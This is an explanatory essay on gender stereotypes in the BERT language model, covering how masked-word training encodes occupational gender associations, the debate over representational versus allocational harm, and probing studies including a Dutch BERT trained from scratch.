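# Gender stereotypes in BERT: representational harm and discrimination

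## What BERT is, and the two kinds of harm

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learned from books and encyclopedia articles by filling in hidden words, and developers use it mainly to classify, match and rank text. Researchers who test it keep finding gender stereotypes in its predictions. A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, and it can be flattering, neutral or hostile. Many of these researchers call the stereotypes in BERT's predictions a harm in their own right, and many also warn that they could lead to unfair treatment, for instance in hiring. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

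In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT associates jobs with gender. They hid the first word of sentences such as "he is a programmer". BERT computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary that could fill the gap, and they compared the probabilities for "he" and "she". Because "he" might be more likely at the start of such a sentence whatever the job, they also hid "programmer" and measured how much the job title changed each pronoun's probability from that baseline. They repeated the test with job titles from the best-paid end of a Maryland county's payroll, and BERT associated most of them more strongly with "he".

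### Training on hidden words

Kurita and colleagues could run this test because Google trained BERT to fill gaps in text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used about 3.3 billion words, 800 million from a collection of books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random (BERT splits rarer words into parts) and hid most of them. The model then had to predict the originals from the remaining text on both sides of each gap.

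BERT's use of context on both sides of a word was new. Comparable models of the time worked from left to right, predicting each word from the words before it. Such a model has no useful context at the start of our example sentence, because the job title comes after the gap, whereas BERT can use the job title. This approach requires hiding the target word during training, because a model given the whole sentence could just copy the answer.

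Devlin and colleagues worried about training the model on text with gaps, because gaps almost never occur in the text that people later feed to it. So the program turned only 80% of the chosen words into gaps, replaced another 10% with random words, and left the last 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original word in all three cases. BERT also had a second training task, in which it received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source text.

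To train BERT on the gap-filling exercise, a program computes a penalty for each gap, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the larger one has 340 million.

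Suppose the text contains a hundred gaps that look alike to the model, and "he" belongs in eighty of them. The average penalty over those gaps is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in the text, whether they come from grammar, as in "my sister said she was late", or from who held which job in the books and articles.

### Contextual embeddings

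Before making a prediction, BERT turns every word of its input into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version. Older systems such as word2vec stored one fixed list per word, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. BERT computes a separate list for each word in each sentence, called a contextual embedding. Models such as BERT that turn text into numerical representations, and are not built to write text, are called encoder models.

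Stating a person's gender in a sentence, as in "she is a plumber", may not override the stereotype attached to the job. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this on a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. They found a direction in the embeddings that separates male words from female words, then checked which side job titles fell on in short sentences that state the gender. The embeddings matched the stated gender far more often when the job was stereotypically associated with that gender. Generic Dutch job titles tended to fall on the male side even when the sentence began with "she".

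This result comes from one Dutch model tested on very short sentences. Dutch also has separate female forms for many job titles, which English mostly lacks, so the result may not transfer to English BERT at the same strength. It is still a good reason not to assume that context corrects the stereotypes a model learns from its training data.

### From general model to working tool

BERT is first trained to fill gaps in a large body of general text, which is called pre-training. Few people need a model that only fills gaps, so a developer then gives it a second, much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, on data for one task.

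Say the task is to sort short biographies by occupation. BERT's input format puts a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's embedding serves as a summary of the whole. The developer adds a single new layer on top, which holds one row of weights for each occupation. Multiplying the summary by those weights gives a score per occupation, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In symbols:

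p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

where C is the summary (768 numbers) and W is the new table of weights. The developer then trains the whole thing on biographies with known occupations.

With ten occupations, the new layer has 7,680 weights. The other 110 million or so parameters come from pre-training, before the classifier is trained on any labelled biographies. This is the simplest reason to expect the classifier to inherit stereotypes from pre-training.

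But fine-tuning adjusts all of those parameters, old and new, so it could in principle overwrite a stereotype as well as pass it on. How much it overwrites has to be measured. Fine-tuning is usually brief. On a standard set of language tasks, Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times, and they report that all their results can be reproduced from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Google cloud machine-learning processor.

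Some developers keep BERT fixed instead of fine-tuning it, and feed its embeddings into a separate, smaller model. This takes less computing and can work almost as well. When Devlin and colleagues tried it on a task of finding names in text, the best fixed set-up scored 96.1 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model of the same size scored 96.4. But fine-tuning can change what BERT has already learned, while a fixed BERT stays the same, so a result about stereotypes in one set-up may not hold in the other.

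Several of the key experiments on gender use RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design but changed how it was trained, because they had concluded that Google left BERT "significantly undertrained". They dropped the passage-matching task, chose new gaps each time a sentence was repeated, and trained for longer on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. The extra text came from news sites, stories, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The two models are similar enough to compare, but because their training text differs in size and source, a stereotype may be stronger in one than in the other.

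### Where the bias sits, and whom it harms

Researchers can look for bias after pre-training or after fine-tuning. Intrinsic bias is bias in the pre-trained model itself, which they measure in its embeddings or word predictions, as in the test with "he" and "she". Extrinsic bias is bias in the results of a task the model is used for, for example if a biography classifier correctly recognises male surgeons more often than female ones.

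Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share and download models, predicts extrinsic bias in BERT from evidence of intrinsic bias. The company wrote the site's public description of BERT because Google's team had not supplied one. That description, *BERT base model (cased)*, shows a few gendered predictions and then states, "This bias will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model." *Bias and limitations*, a page of the company's online course, similarly warns that fine-tuning will not make the bias disappear. Both pages might be right, but neither tests the prediction, and developers who download the model are given it as fact.

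Whether anyone is harmed is a separate question. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and sorted the possible harms into two categories that most of the field now uses.

Representational harm is harm done when a system demeans, stereotypes or fails to recognise a social group. If a writing tool completes "the man worked as a" with "lawyer" and "doctor", and "the woman worked as a" with "nurse" and "maid", it stereotypes women. (Those four words are among BERT's own top suggestions on the Hugging Face page.)

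A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between groups. For example, a program that ranks job applications causes this harm if it ranks a woman below an equally qualified man for a programming job.

Representational harm and discrimination can each occur without the other. The writing tool doesn't deny anyone a job. The ranking program might push a woman down the list without ever displaying a gendered word, so she would be rejected without seeing a stereotype she could point to.

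Stańczak and Augenstein go further on representational harm. They write that it shows up when a model's embeddings and parameters capture associations between gender and certain concepts. This seems to place the harm inside the model before anyone has read an output, which is a strong position that needs an argument.

### Why a model from 2018 still matters

Developers still use BERT, though it looks dated next to the text-writing AI systems that most people know in late 2026. Hugging Face's website shows how many times people or programs downloaded the most popular version of BERT over the past month. The count was 67.7 million in late May 2026 on Hugging Face's *BERT release* page, 41.8 million by mid-June on its *BERT community* page, and 97 million in late July in *BERT*, a collection by the user Nomoss.

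Those swings are a reason to be careful with the numbers. The files last changed in February 2024, and it seems unlikely that the number of people using them more than doubled in six weeks. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a download count measures the retrieval of files. One company whose servers fetch the model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. But there is not much else to go by. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records for 851,000 models, treats downloads as the closest available proxy for adoption.

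Download counts across many models smooth out some of the noise. A community article on Hugging Face (2025) looked at the site's 50 most downloaded publishers, who account for about 80% of all its downloads. Text encoders made up more than 45% of these publishers' downloads, and decoders, the type of model behind chatbots, made up 9.5%. BERT alone accounted for 64% of Google's downloads, and RoBERTa for 48% of Meta's, compared with 9% for Meta's much more famous Llama models. These figures don't show that encoders are used more than chatbots, because, as the article itself suggests, people mostly reach chatbots through the companies' own services, which download counts don't include.

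BERT-type encoders are used mostly for search, matching and sorting. In April 2026, those listed on Hugging Face included one for measuring how similar two sentences are (199 million downloads), one for ranking search results (14 million) and one for classifying the sentiment of reviews in several languages (1.25 million), along with versions for clinical notes and legal documents. The sentence-similarity model was the most downloaded model on the site in July, by Friedman's count. These models are related to BERT but have had their own training, so a stereotype in BERT is only a reason to check them. We also can't tell from download counts whether anyone is using them on job applications.

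Developers are also still building models based on BERT's design. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder for search and classification that was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It can take in 8,192 tokens at once, enough for a whole CV and cover letter, while BERT's limit is 512.

### From the text to a person

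Several things have to happen in order for a stereotype in BERT to keep a woman from getting a programming job. The training text has to pair programming with men more than with women, and BERT has to encode that pairing in its parameters. The encoding then has to persist through fine-tuning and change an output, such as a score or a place in a ranking. Finally, somebody has to act on the output, and the woman has to be worse off than an equally qualified man would have been.

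The claim that the stereotype is harmful in itself requires only that the stereotype appear in the training text and that BERT encode it. Depending on how one defines harm, it may also require that a reader see a stereotyped output. The claim about discrimination depends on every link in the chain, so it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest link.

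## When an encoded stereotype counts as a harm

Whether BERT's gender stereotypes are harmful in themselves depends partly on what counts as harm. Most researchers in the field distinguish allocational harm from representational harm, as Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach first did in their 2017 paper *The Problem With Bias*.

Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, took the distinction to a much bigger audience that year in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Long Beach, California, which drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Her example of an allocational harm, as Gizmodo (2017) reported, was a bank's program that keeps rejecting women's mortgage applications. Representational harms, she said, happen when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity".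 They can happen even when the system withholds no resource.

Crawford used Latanya Sweeney's 2013 research to show how the two harms connect. Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see the advertisement and reject the applicant, which would be an allocational harm. Crawford argued that linking Black people with crime does harm even if no employer sees the advertisement, because it affects how society understands them.

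Her slides, which the technology site Packt Hub summarised, help explain why harms of allocation are easier to study than harms of representation. Allocation happens at a particular moment and researchers can count it, while representation works slowly through attitudes and beliefs and is hard to put into a formula. The slides gave a 2016 study of gender and occupations in word embeddings as an example of stereotyping, so the discussion included stereotypes encoded in models from the beginning.

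But the slides also placed representational harm "at the root" of allocational harm, which is a separate claim about cause and effect. Someone can accept that stereotypes are harmful in themselves and still doubt that they cause many unfair mortgage decisions.

### What researchers worried about and what they measured

Three years later, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) checked how researchers were using the distinction. They searched the main archive of language-processing research for papers on "bias" or "fairness" available before May 2020, and followed the citations to and from each one. They also looked through other major conferences but found no additional papers. They excluded work on speech, which left 146 papers, 54 of them about embeddings.

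For each paper, they recorded the motive (why its authors thought bias mattered) and the technique (what the authors proposed to measure or fix). A paper could fall into several categories, so the columns below total more than 146.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
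| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |

"Stereotyping" here means spreading negative generalisations about a group. "Other representational harms" includes software that works worse for some groups, and language that denigrates a group or misrepresents its share of the population. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for their work, and often cited concerns about performance instead.

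Thirty papers cited harms such as lost jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. By contrast, more papers measured stereotyping than gave it as a reason for the work. In their talk slides, Blodgett and colleagues say that papers on embeddings cite concerns ranging from CV filtering to the under-recognition of women, but generally all measure stereotyping.

They also found that 16% of the papers conflated the two harms in their motives. These papers named an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, usually an imagined effect of the stereotype on CV filtering. Many used the imagined effect to justify studying the stereotype, but did not measure that effect.

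Part of the reason is probably practical. A researcher can download a model and test it against a list of occupations on a laptop, but measuring unfair hiring requires applications, decisions, and a way to tell which applicants were equally qualified.

The survey counts what researchers set out to do, so it doesn't establish whether BERT discriminates. It also stops about a year and a half after BERT's release. But it shows that, as of 2020, researchers had warned about jobs and credit in dozens of papers, with almost no measurements to support the warnings.

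### Why language might do harm without an employer

Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language helps keep some groups above others. They also want researchers to match their methods to their motives, which could support measuring hiring instead of stereotypes when the concern is discrimination in hiring.

People learn about social groups largely through language. They use words to name the groups, mark who belongs to them, and pass on beliefs about their members. A label can also place a group above or below others. Blodgett and colleagues cite the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stereotypes of Black women in literature, news and television provide a justification for their continued oppression. They also cite campaigns for "gender-fair" language, whose supporters hope that more equal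 ways of talking about women and men will make their social standing more equal.

On this view, software that produces stereotyped language adds to the stereotypes already in books and newspapers. It could help keep women's standing low even if it never rejected anyone's job application.

This argument is fairly convincing about language as a whole, but it does much less to show how much any one model contributes. The phrase "in their own right" can also mislead. For Blodgett and colleagues, the harm doesn't depend on anything an employer does, but it still depends on language affecting people's beliefs and standing, which is also a causal claim that needs testing.

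### The argument applied to BERT

Applied to BERT, the argument runs:

1. BERT links gender to social roles, such as occupations.
2. That link is a stereotype.
3. Reproducing the stereotype helps to entrench a hierarchy in which men stand above women.
4. So BERT does harm, whatever any employer later does.

There is good evidence that BERT links gender to occupations. For example, Kurita and colleagues found that it associates most of the best-paid job titles they tested with "he". But such a link isn't automatically a stereotype, let alone a harmful one.

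Blodgett (2021), in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, makes this point with a bias score that Bordia and Bowman proposed in 2019. For any word w, the score is:

bias(w) = log( p(w | f) / p(w | m) )

Here p(w | f) is the probability of the word appearing near female words such as "she" and "woman", and p(w | m) is the same for male words. A word scores zero if it appears equally often near both. If "nurse" appears four times as often near female words as near male ones, its score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

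If every nonzero score is a bias, then in an ideal text no ordinary word leans towards either gender. Blodgett calls this a very strong standard. By that standard, "pregnant" would be a problem. She argues that a correlation alone does not show that anything is morally wrong, and that one also has to consider the task, the setting and the consequences of the output. A correlation is more likely to do harm if it makes a system work worse for some users or matches an existing harmful association.

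Removing a correlation can also do harm. Blodgett uses "alienation" to mean denying the relevance of social categories that matter. If a program summarised an account of an atrocity without saying which group the victims belonged to, the summary would be neutral between groups but would hide what happened. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case from image tagging, where software attaches descriptive words to pictures. The tags "people", "walking" and "street" are correct for a photograph of suffragists on a march, but they omit the important fact that the people are campaigning for women's right to vote.

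BERT should keep some links between gender and other words. Its link between men and well-paid jobs is much harder to defend than its link between women and pregnancy, because it matches an old belief about who belongs in those jobs. An obvious objection is that men do hold most of those jobs.

### When the statistics are right

Most programmers are men. If BERT gives "he" a higher probability than "she" before "is a programmer", maybe it is only describing the workforce.

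Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, traces this objection to what the philosopher Erin Beeghly calls the "falsity hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes are by nature false or inaccurate. Beeghly rejects this hypothesis and argues that stereotypes are about power and can sustain a hierarchy whether or not they are accurate. Kong applies her argument to software that portrays doctors and chief executives as male. These portrayals match a real pattern but also reinforce the expectation that men will hold prestigious positions.

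Some image taggers tend to attach words about professions to pictures of men and words about appearance to pictures of women. Katzman and colleagues argue that this stereotyping is harmful even if every tag is correct. A tagger may correctly label a man as a lawyer and a woman as having long hair, but across thousands of pictures such tags present work as the important thing about men and looks as the important thing about women.

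Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, are more willing to defend accurate associations. Their example is a model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. This might accurately describe the current economy, and a government could use it to design better access to credit. If a developer removed the association, lenders might approve people for loans without the support they need, which could leave them worse off.

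These positions are closer than they look, because much of the disagreement is about the word "stereotype". If a stereotype is any generalised belief about a group, flattering or hostile, then "programmers are men" is a stereotype whether 55% or 95% of programmers are men, and calling it one is not in itself a criticism. Katzman and colleagues make the term critical by defining stereotypes as over-generalised beliefs that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. On their definition, inspecting BERT's probabilities isn't enough to show that its link is a stereotype. One would also have to show that the link helps to reproduce a hierarchy. On either definition, the case for calling the link a harm depends mostly on that claim about hierarchy.

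The appeal to accuracy also justifies less of BERT's behaviour than it seems to. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, not payroll records, so its probabilities could exaggerate the real gender imbalance in occupations. One way to check is to test it on occupations that employ about as many women as men, as Bartl and colleagues did.

An accurate probability can also produce an inaccurate output. Suppose 80% of programmers are men, and BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.8 in sentences about a programmer. A tool that always chooses the most likely word will write "he" every time, so none of the programmers in its text will be women.

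BERT's suggestions for "the man worked as a" include "lawyer" and "doctor". Workforce figures don't explain why it suggests those two jobs, because the relevant statistic is the share of men who hold each job, not the share of each job held by men. Even if most lawyers are men, far more men drive lorries than practise law.

Workforce figures are irrelevant once a sentence states someone's gender. The Dutch model that Klein and colleagues trained tended to represent job titles as male even after "she". Nobody can defend this as a good guess about the person's gender, because "she" already specifies it.

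The defence that an encoded stereotype is accurate is strongest when the model only gives a probability about an unnamed member of an occupation, and it is weak for several of the outputs that people complain about.

### What it takes to entrench a hierarchy

The claim that BERT helps to entrench a hierarchy is harder to test, partly because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence and many never define harm. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) say in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that the overwhelming majority of articles on harms from algorithms don't define the term.

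Those who do offer an account tend to start either from what a system does or from what happens to people. Blodgett, like Katzman and colleagues, starts from the system. Blodgett lists six types of representational harm: alienation, worse quality of service, stereotyping, denigration and stigmatisation, erasure, and barriers to taking part in public life. Katzman and colleagues list four for image tagging. They keep stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and add "reifying" groups, which means treating categories such as gender as natural and fixed.

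Katzman and colleagues insist that these are harms to the standing of a group, not to particular individuals, and so affect all its members. A woman who has never heard of image tagging would still be worse off if tagging software lowered the standing of women.

This approach is convenient because researchers don't need to recruit anybody. They can run a model, inspect the output and decide whether it fits one of the types. But they have to assume that the output is connected to the hierarchy.

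Chien and Danks object to this assumption. They argue that existing definitions describe an output alongside a social problem and only imply that the output causes the problem. An output might only reflect existing inequality without adding to it. People also don't believe everything they read, and may dismiss a stereotype based on their own experience.

Chien and Danks therefore define a representational harm as a change in what someone believes, feels or pays attention to that could leave that person worse off. For example, someone might consider a narrower range of jobs. They cite male nurses who face questions about their competence and masculinity, and girls who play football worse when they believe that girls are worse at it. Hostile behaviour towards a group may be a symptom of such changes, but it isn't the harm itself.

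This harm happens in people, so researchers can look for it with psychological tools. Chien and Danks list existing questionnaires on social anxiety, distress and regret over decisions. They warn that surveying users after every encounter with software could bias the results and leave users less satisfied, so researchers would often have to infer psychological changes from behaviour.

They also point out that an effect can be too small to matter for one person and still matter for a group. Suppose stereotyped text lowers each woman's chance of applying for a certain kind of job from 10% to 9%. Hardly any individual would notice, but 100,000 women would submit 1,000 fewer applications, even though no employer had rejected anyone.

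Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two approaches in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, developed by the philosopher J. L. Austin, treats speaking as a way of doing things. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says certain words, makes a request by saying them, and affects the listener, who might pass the salt or misunderstand.

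Corvi and colleagues apply this to systems that generate text. They classify stereotyping by its purpose, as an act an output performs in communicating. They classify representational harm as an effect, which they define as entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. On their analysis, Katzman and colleagues mostly sorted system behaviours, while Chien and Danks sorted effects, so the two lists are compatible.

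They then make the stronger claim that a system entrenches a hierarchy at the moment it produces an output that represents the world in terms of that hierarchy. People's beliefs and feelings may change at the same moment or later.

If any stereotyped output entrenches a hierarchy just by being produced, we don't need to study readers to show that it does. But it's hard to see how a sentence nobody reads could entrench anything, especially given Corvi and colleagues' own theory of meaning. Software has no intentions, so they locate the meaning of its output in how a human reader interprets it. An output without a reader would then seem to have no meaning, and it would be odd if it still affected society.

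Their account also doesn't distinguish between a stereotype on a page with a million visitors and one in a log file, at least in terms of entrenchment. Chien and Danks's account easily does, which makes it the better guide to how much harm a system does. But using it requires evidence that researchers can get only from experiments on the people who see the outputs.

BERT also fits awkwardly into Corvi and colleagues' scheme because the scheme classifies individual outputs. They count an output as stereotyping if it treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other groups, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. One of their examples is "Gay men are not very masculine". By contrast, "the woman worked as a nurse" describes one woman without generalising. The stereotype appears only when someone compares what BERT predicts for women with what it predicts for men.

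Most of the evidence about BERT consists of comparisons between probabilities. Corvi and colleagues say that they look for particular behaviours and leave such comparisons aside, though they believe their framework could cover them with some adaptation. Any verdict on BERT from their theory is therefore an inference, even where BERT fills in words that people can read.

### Unequal standing as the wrong

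Why would it be wrong for BERT to help entrench a hierarchy a little, if no woman lost a job or a loan because of it?

Kong argues that most research on fairness in machine learning can't explain when an encoded stereotype counts as a harm, because it rests on distributive equality, the idea that society should distribute goods such as opportunities equally. That idea explains what is wrong with a program that denies women mortgages, but it is little help with a program that portrays every doctor as a man, because the portrayal takes no goods from anybody.

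Kong turns instead to relational equality, which she draws mainly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. On this view, the point of equality is a society in which people relate to one another as equals. A social hierarchy is wrong because it sorts people into superiors and inferiors by group, and because laws, norms and habits keep it going.

Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of esteem, standing and domination. In a hierarchy of esteem, society stigmatises some groups and honours others. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give more weight to some groups' interests. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to the unaccountable authority of others. Kong places stereotyping under esteem. She argues that when software portrays doctors and chief executives as men, it contributes to the perception that these jobs suit men better, and so lowers people's esteem for the women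 who do them.

This supplies a reason missing from the argument about BERT. If it is wrong in itself for people to relate as unequals, anything that entrenches such relations contributes to a wrong, even if every employer behaves perfectly. People who think that only material losses matter won't accept this, but most people would object to a school that taught girls to defer to boys, even if the girls later got the same jobs.

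Anderson's hierarchy of esteem fits BERT less well than Kong's examples suggest. As Kong reports it, the hierarchy involves publicly endorsed stereotypes that present a group as deserving dishonour, contempt or hatred. Associating women with nursing isn't contemptuous, so one also has to assume that society pays and respects nurses less than doctors, and that the association steers women towards the less respected role. That is plausible, and it is consistent with what Kurita and colleagues found for well-paid jobs.

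Relational equality also can't show that BERT affects esteem, only why such an effect would matter. Kong says that portraying chief executives as men might discourage girls from the job, but experiments would have to test whether it does.

### Before anyone sees the output

The discussion so far assumes that BERT's stereotypes appear in some output. Stańczak and Augenstein seem to place representational harm earlier, in the embeddings and parameters themselves. This difference matters a great deal for BERT because many systems built on it never show anyone a word that BERT predicted.

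Katzman and colleagues come closest to supporting them. They include looking inside a model among their five measurement methods. If a tagger shouldn't identify gender but encodes it internally, they take this as a sign that it may be using gender where it shouldn't. They also attribute some taggers' tendency to label female doctors as nurses to the way those systems internally link medical jobs with gender.

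But in that example, the label "nurse" is what stereotypes women, and the internal link explains why the label appeared. Katzman and colleagues warn that no single measurement method is definitive, and that the method alone doesn't show which harm a researcher meant to measure. Their work supports looking inside a model for evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is located there.

Accounts that define representational harm by its effects leave even less room for harm inside a model. For Chien and Danks, harm requires a change in a person's mind, and a number in a file changes nobody's mind until it influences something a person encounters. Corvi and colleagues define the harm as an effect of an output. They don't discuss models like BERT, so the rest is an inference from their theory. An embedding is not an utterance, and no reader interprets it, so a stereotype that stays inside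 BERT could cause representational harm but would not yet be an instance of it.

Developers download BERT to build on it, so a stereotype encoded in the model may turn up in many products at once. This is a strong reason to care about the encoding, but it shows a risk of harm rather than a harm that has already happened. Similarly, a printing plate with a slur on it has insulted nobody while it is locked in a storeroom. The owner should still destroy it, and the case for doing so gets stronger with every copy of the plate that goes out to other printers.

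Another reply, based on relational equality, is that it may be disrespectful to build widely used tools on a model that associates women with lesser jobs, even if nobody ever sees the associations. If so, the developers might wrong women without harming any of them. This is hard to rule out, but Anderson's account of esteem is about stereotypes that a society endorses in public. BERT's associations are stored in 110 million numbers that nobody can read, which would be an unusual form of public endorsement. Google's engineers also chose only the text and the training method, not the associations themselves, so any disrespect would have to lie in releasing the model without checking it or warning people.

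It seems more accurate, then, to call an encoded stereotype a risk of representational harm, which becomes a harm when some output shows the stereotype to people. BERT can still do harm by this standard, because an output doesn't have to be a sentence. Crawford's slides, as Packt Hub described them, included an image search for "CEOs" that showed a single woman, at the very bottom of the page. The search engine had only ranked pictures, and ranking is one of the main jobs that developers give to models like BERT.

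Labels can stereotype people in the same way. Corvi and colleagues are willing to treat the tags that software attaches to images as generated language. On that view, the labels a BERT classifier attaches to people's biographies could plausibly count as generated language too, provided somebody reads the labels.

Often nobody sees the stereotype a model encodes. It could still keep a woman from getting an interview if the model is used to rank job applications, and evidence that stereotypes are harmful in themselves wouldn't show that this had happened.

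## How BERT comes to encode gender

The gap-filling exercise that taught BERT its grammar also taught it to link nurses with women.

When the hidden word is "she" in both "My sister said ___ was late" and "The nurse said ___ was late", training adjusts BERT's parameters to make "she" slightly more probable in each gap. The adjustment affects the numbers that represent "sister" or "nurse", how strongly BERT draws on that word to fill the gap, and how it turns the result into a prediction. Over many sentences, these small changes add up for "sister", because the pronoun that refers to her is nearly always "she". For "nurse" they partly cancel, because some nurses in the text are men, and BERT's prediction settles near the proportion in the text.

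The word "sister" means a woman, while "nurse" is linked to women only by stereotype. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) call the first kind of information factual gender and the second gender bias. BERT's training loss treats both the same way. A model that ignored the stereotype would do worse at predicting masked words, because its probabilities would no longer match the text.

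### Who appears in the training text

BERT learns about gender from its training text, which mentions men more often than women. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) counted pronouns in the book collection and in their own copy of English Wikipedia. In the books, 18.7 million sentences contained "he", "him" or "his", and 13.5 million contained "she", "her" or "hers". In Wikipedia, the counts were 16.3 million and 4.82 million. The books make up about a quarter of BERT's training text by length, but they contain almost three quarters of the sentences with a female pronoun. BERT therefore probably learned about "she" mostly from books, many of them fiction.

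They also counted how often the pronouns share a sentence with occupations that mostly men or mostly women do in the United States. Multiplying out their percentages gives the number of sentences with a male pronoun for each one with a female pronoun:

| Text | All sentences | With a job mostly men do | With a job mostly women do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Books | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

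Male pronouns are more common even around jobs that mostly women do. The text leans towards "he" overall, and more strongly for some jobs than for others. These patterns are a rough guide to what BERT could learn, because a pronoun near a job title may refer to someone else, as in "he thanked the nurse".

*Stereotype and Skew* (2021) states a belief that BERT leans towards men mainly because of gender imbalance in its training text, and notes that only 15.5% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women. Testing that explanation would require training a second BERT the same way on balanced text. Equal numbers of biographies might not remove the lean, because Wikipedia also describes women differently. Women's biographies are more likely to mention marriage or divorce, according to research cited in *Mind the GAP* (2018).

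Text is also an unreliable record of the world. Stańczak and Augenstein use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often writers describe something and how often it happens. *The Birth of Bias*, by van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), gives some idea of its size. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. For each of 54 occupations, they measured how much more strongly the text associated it with male words than with female ones. This measure correlated at only 0.33 with the gender balance of the American workforce (1 would be a perfect match). The trained model's associations correlated with it at about 0.4. If BERT is similar, its stereotypes correspond only loosely to who does which job.

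The researchers also saved copies of the model during training, which let them see when each stereotype appeared. The model began to associate "nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, with women earlier than it did "receptionist", which occurs 66 times.

### The gender direction

To follow gender inside a model, researchers need a way to read it off the embeddings. Van der Wal and colleagues collected words that name men or women by definition, such as "king" and "queen". They then trained a linear classifier called a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The classifier learns a weight vector w, with one number for each number in an embedding. This vector points straight across the boundary, from the female side to the male side, and is called the gender direction. Any embedding x then gets a gender score:

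score(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For the smaller BERT, n is 768. A positive score puts the word on the male side and a negative score on the female side. Researchers can then score words outside the classifier's training list, such as occupations.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "father" at (1, 1), "uncle" at (2, 0), "mother" at (−1, −1) and "aunt" at (−2, 0). The widest-margin boundary is the diagonal line on which the two numbers add up to zero, and w is (1, 1), so a word's score is the sum of its two numbers. "Father" and "uncle" both score 2, and "mother" and "aunt" both score −2. If "plumber" is at (3, −1), it also scores 2, so it lies as far to the male side as "father". If "nurse" is at (1, −2), it scores −1 and falls on the female side. The score reflects nothing else about a word, so a point at (10, −8) would also score 2.

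### A Dutch BERT trained from scratch

Google published only the finished BERT, which doesn't show how its associations developed, so Klein and colleagues trained their own BERT on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and saved copies along the way. For each copy, they trained a new classifier on the contextual embeddings of words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother), using up to 200 occurrences of each word. They tested each classifier only on words it had not been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

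At first, the classifier did no better than chance. Its accuracy passed 68% by the end of the second epoch (a full pass through the training text) and levelled off above 92% after about 20 epochs. By then, a flat boundary separated most male words from most female ones.

Klein and colleagues also looked for a single number in the embedding that encodes gender. Van der Wal and colleagues had found one in the LSTM, and a classifier using that number alone was about 90% accurate. In the Dutch BERT, the best single number, in position 211, gave about 77%. Removing it made little difference, since a classifier using the other 767 numbers still scored above 92%. Far more positions helped to identify male words than female ones. They take this as a sign that the model treats male as the default.

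The main experiment used 5,148 sentences of the form "she is a plumber" or "the man is a nurse". It tested whether the score of the job title's embedding, taken from the last layer, matched the gender of the subject. A sentence counted as stereotypical if most people in that job in the Netherlands had the subject's gender. Each job title came in a general form, such as "verpleger" (nurse), and a female form, such as "verpleegster". The sentences about men used only the general form.

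| Sentences | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.55% | 43.71% |
| Male subject | 93% | 40% |
| Female subject | 78% | 46% |
| Female subject, female form | 97% | 83% |
| Female subject, general form | 60% | 9% |

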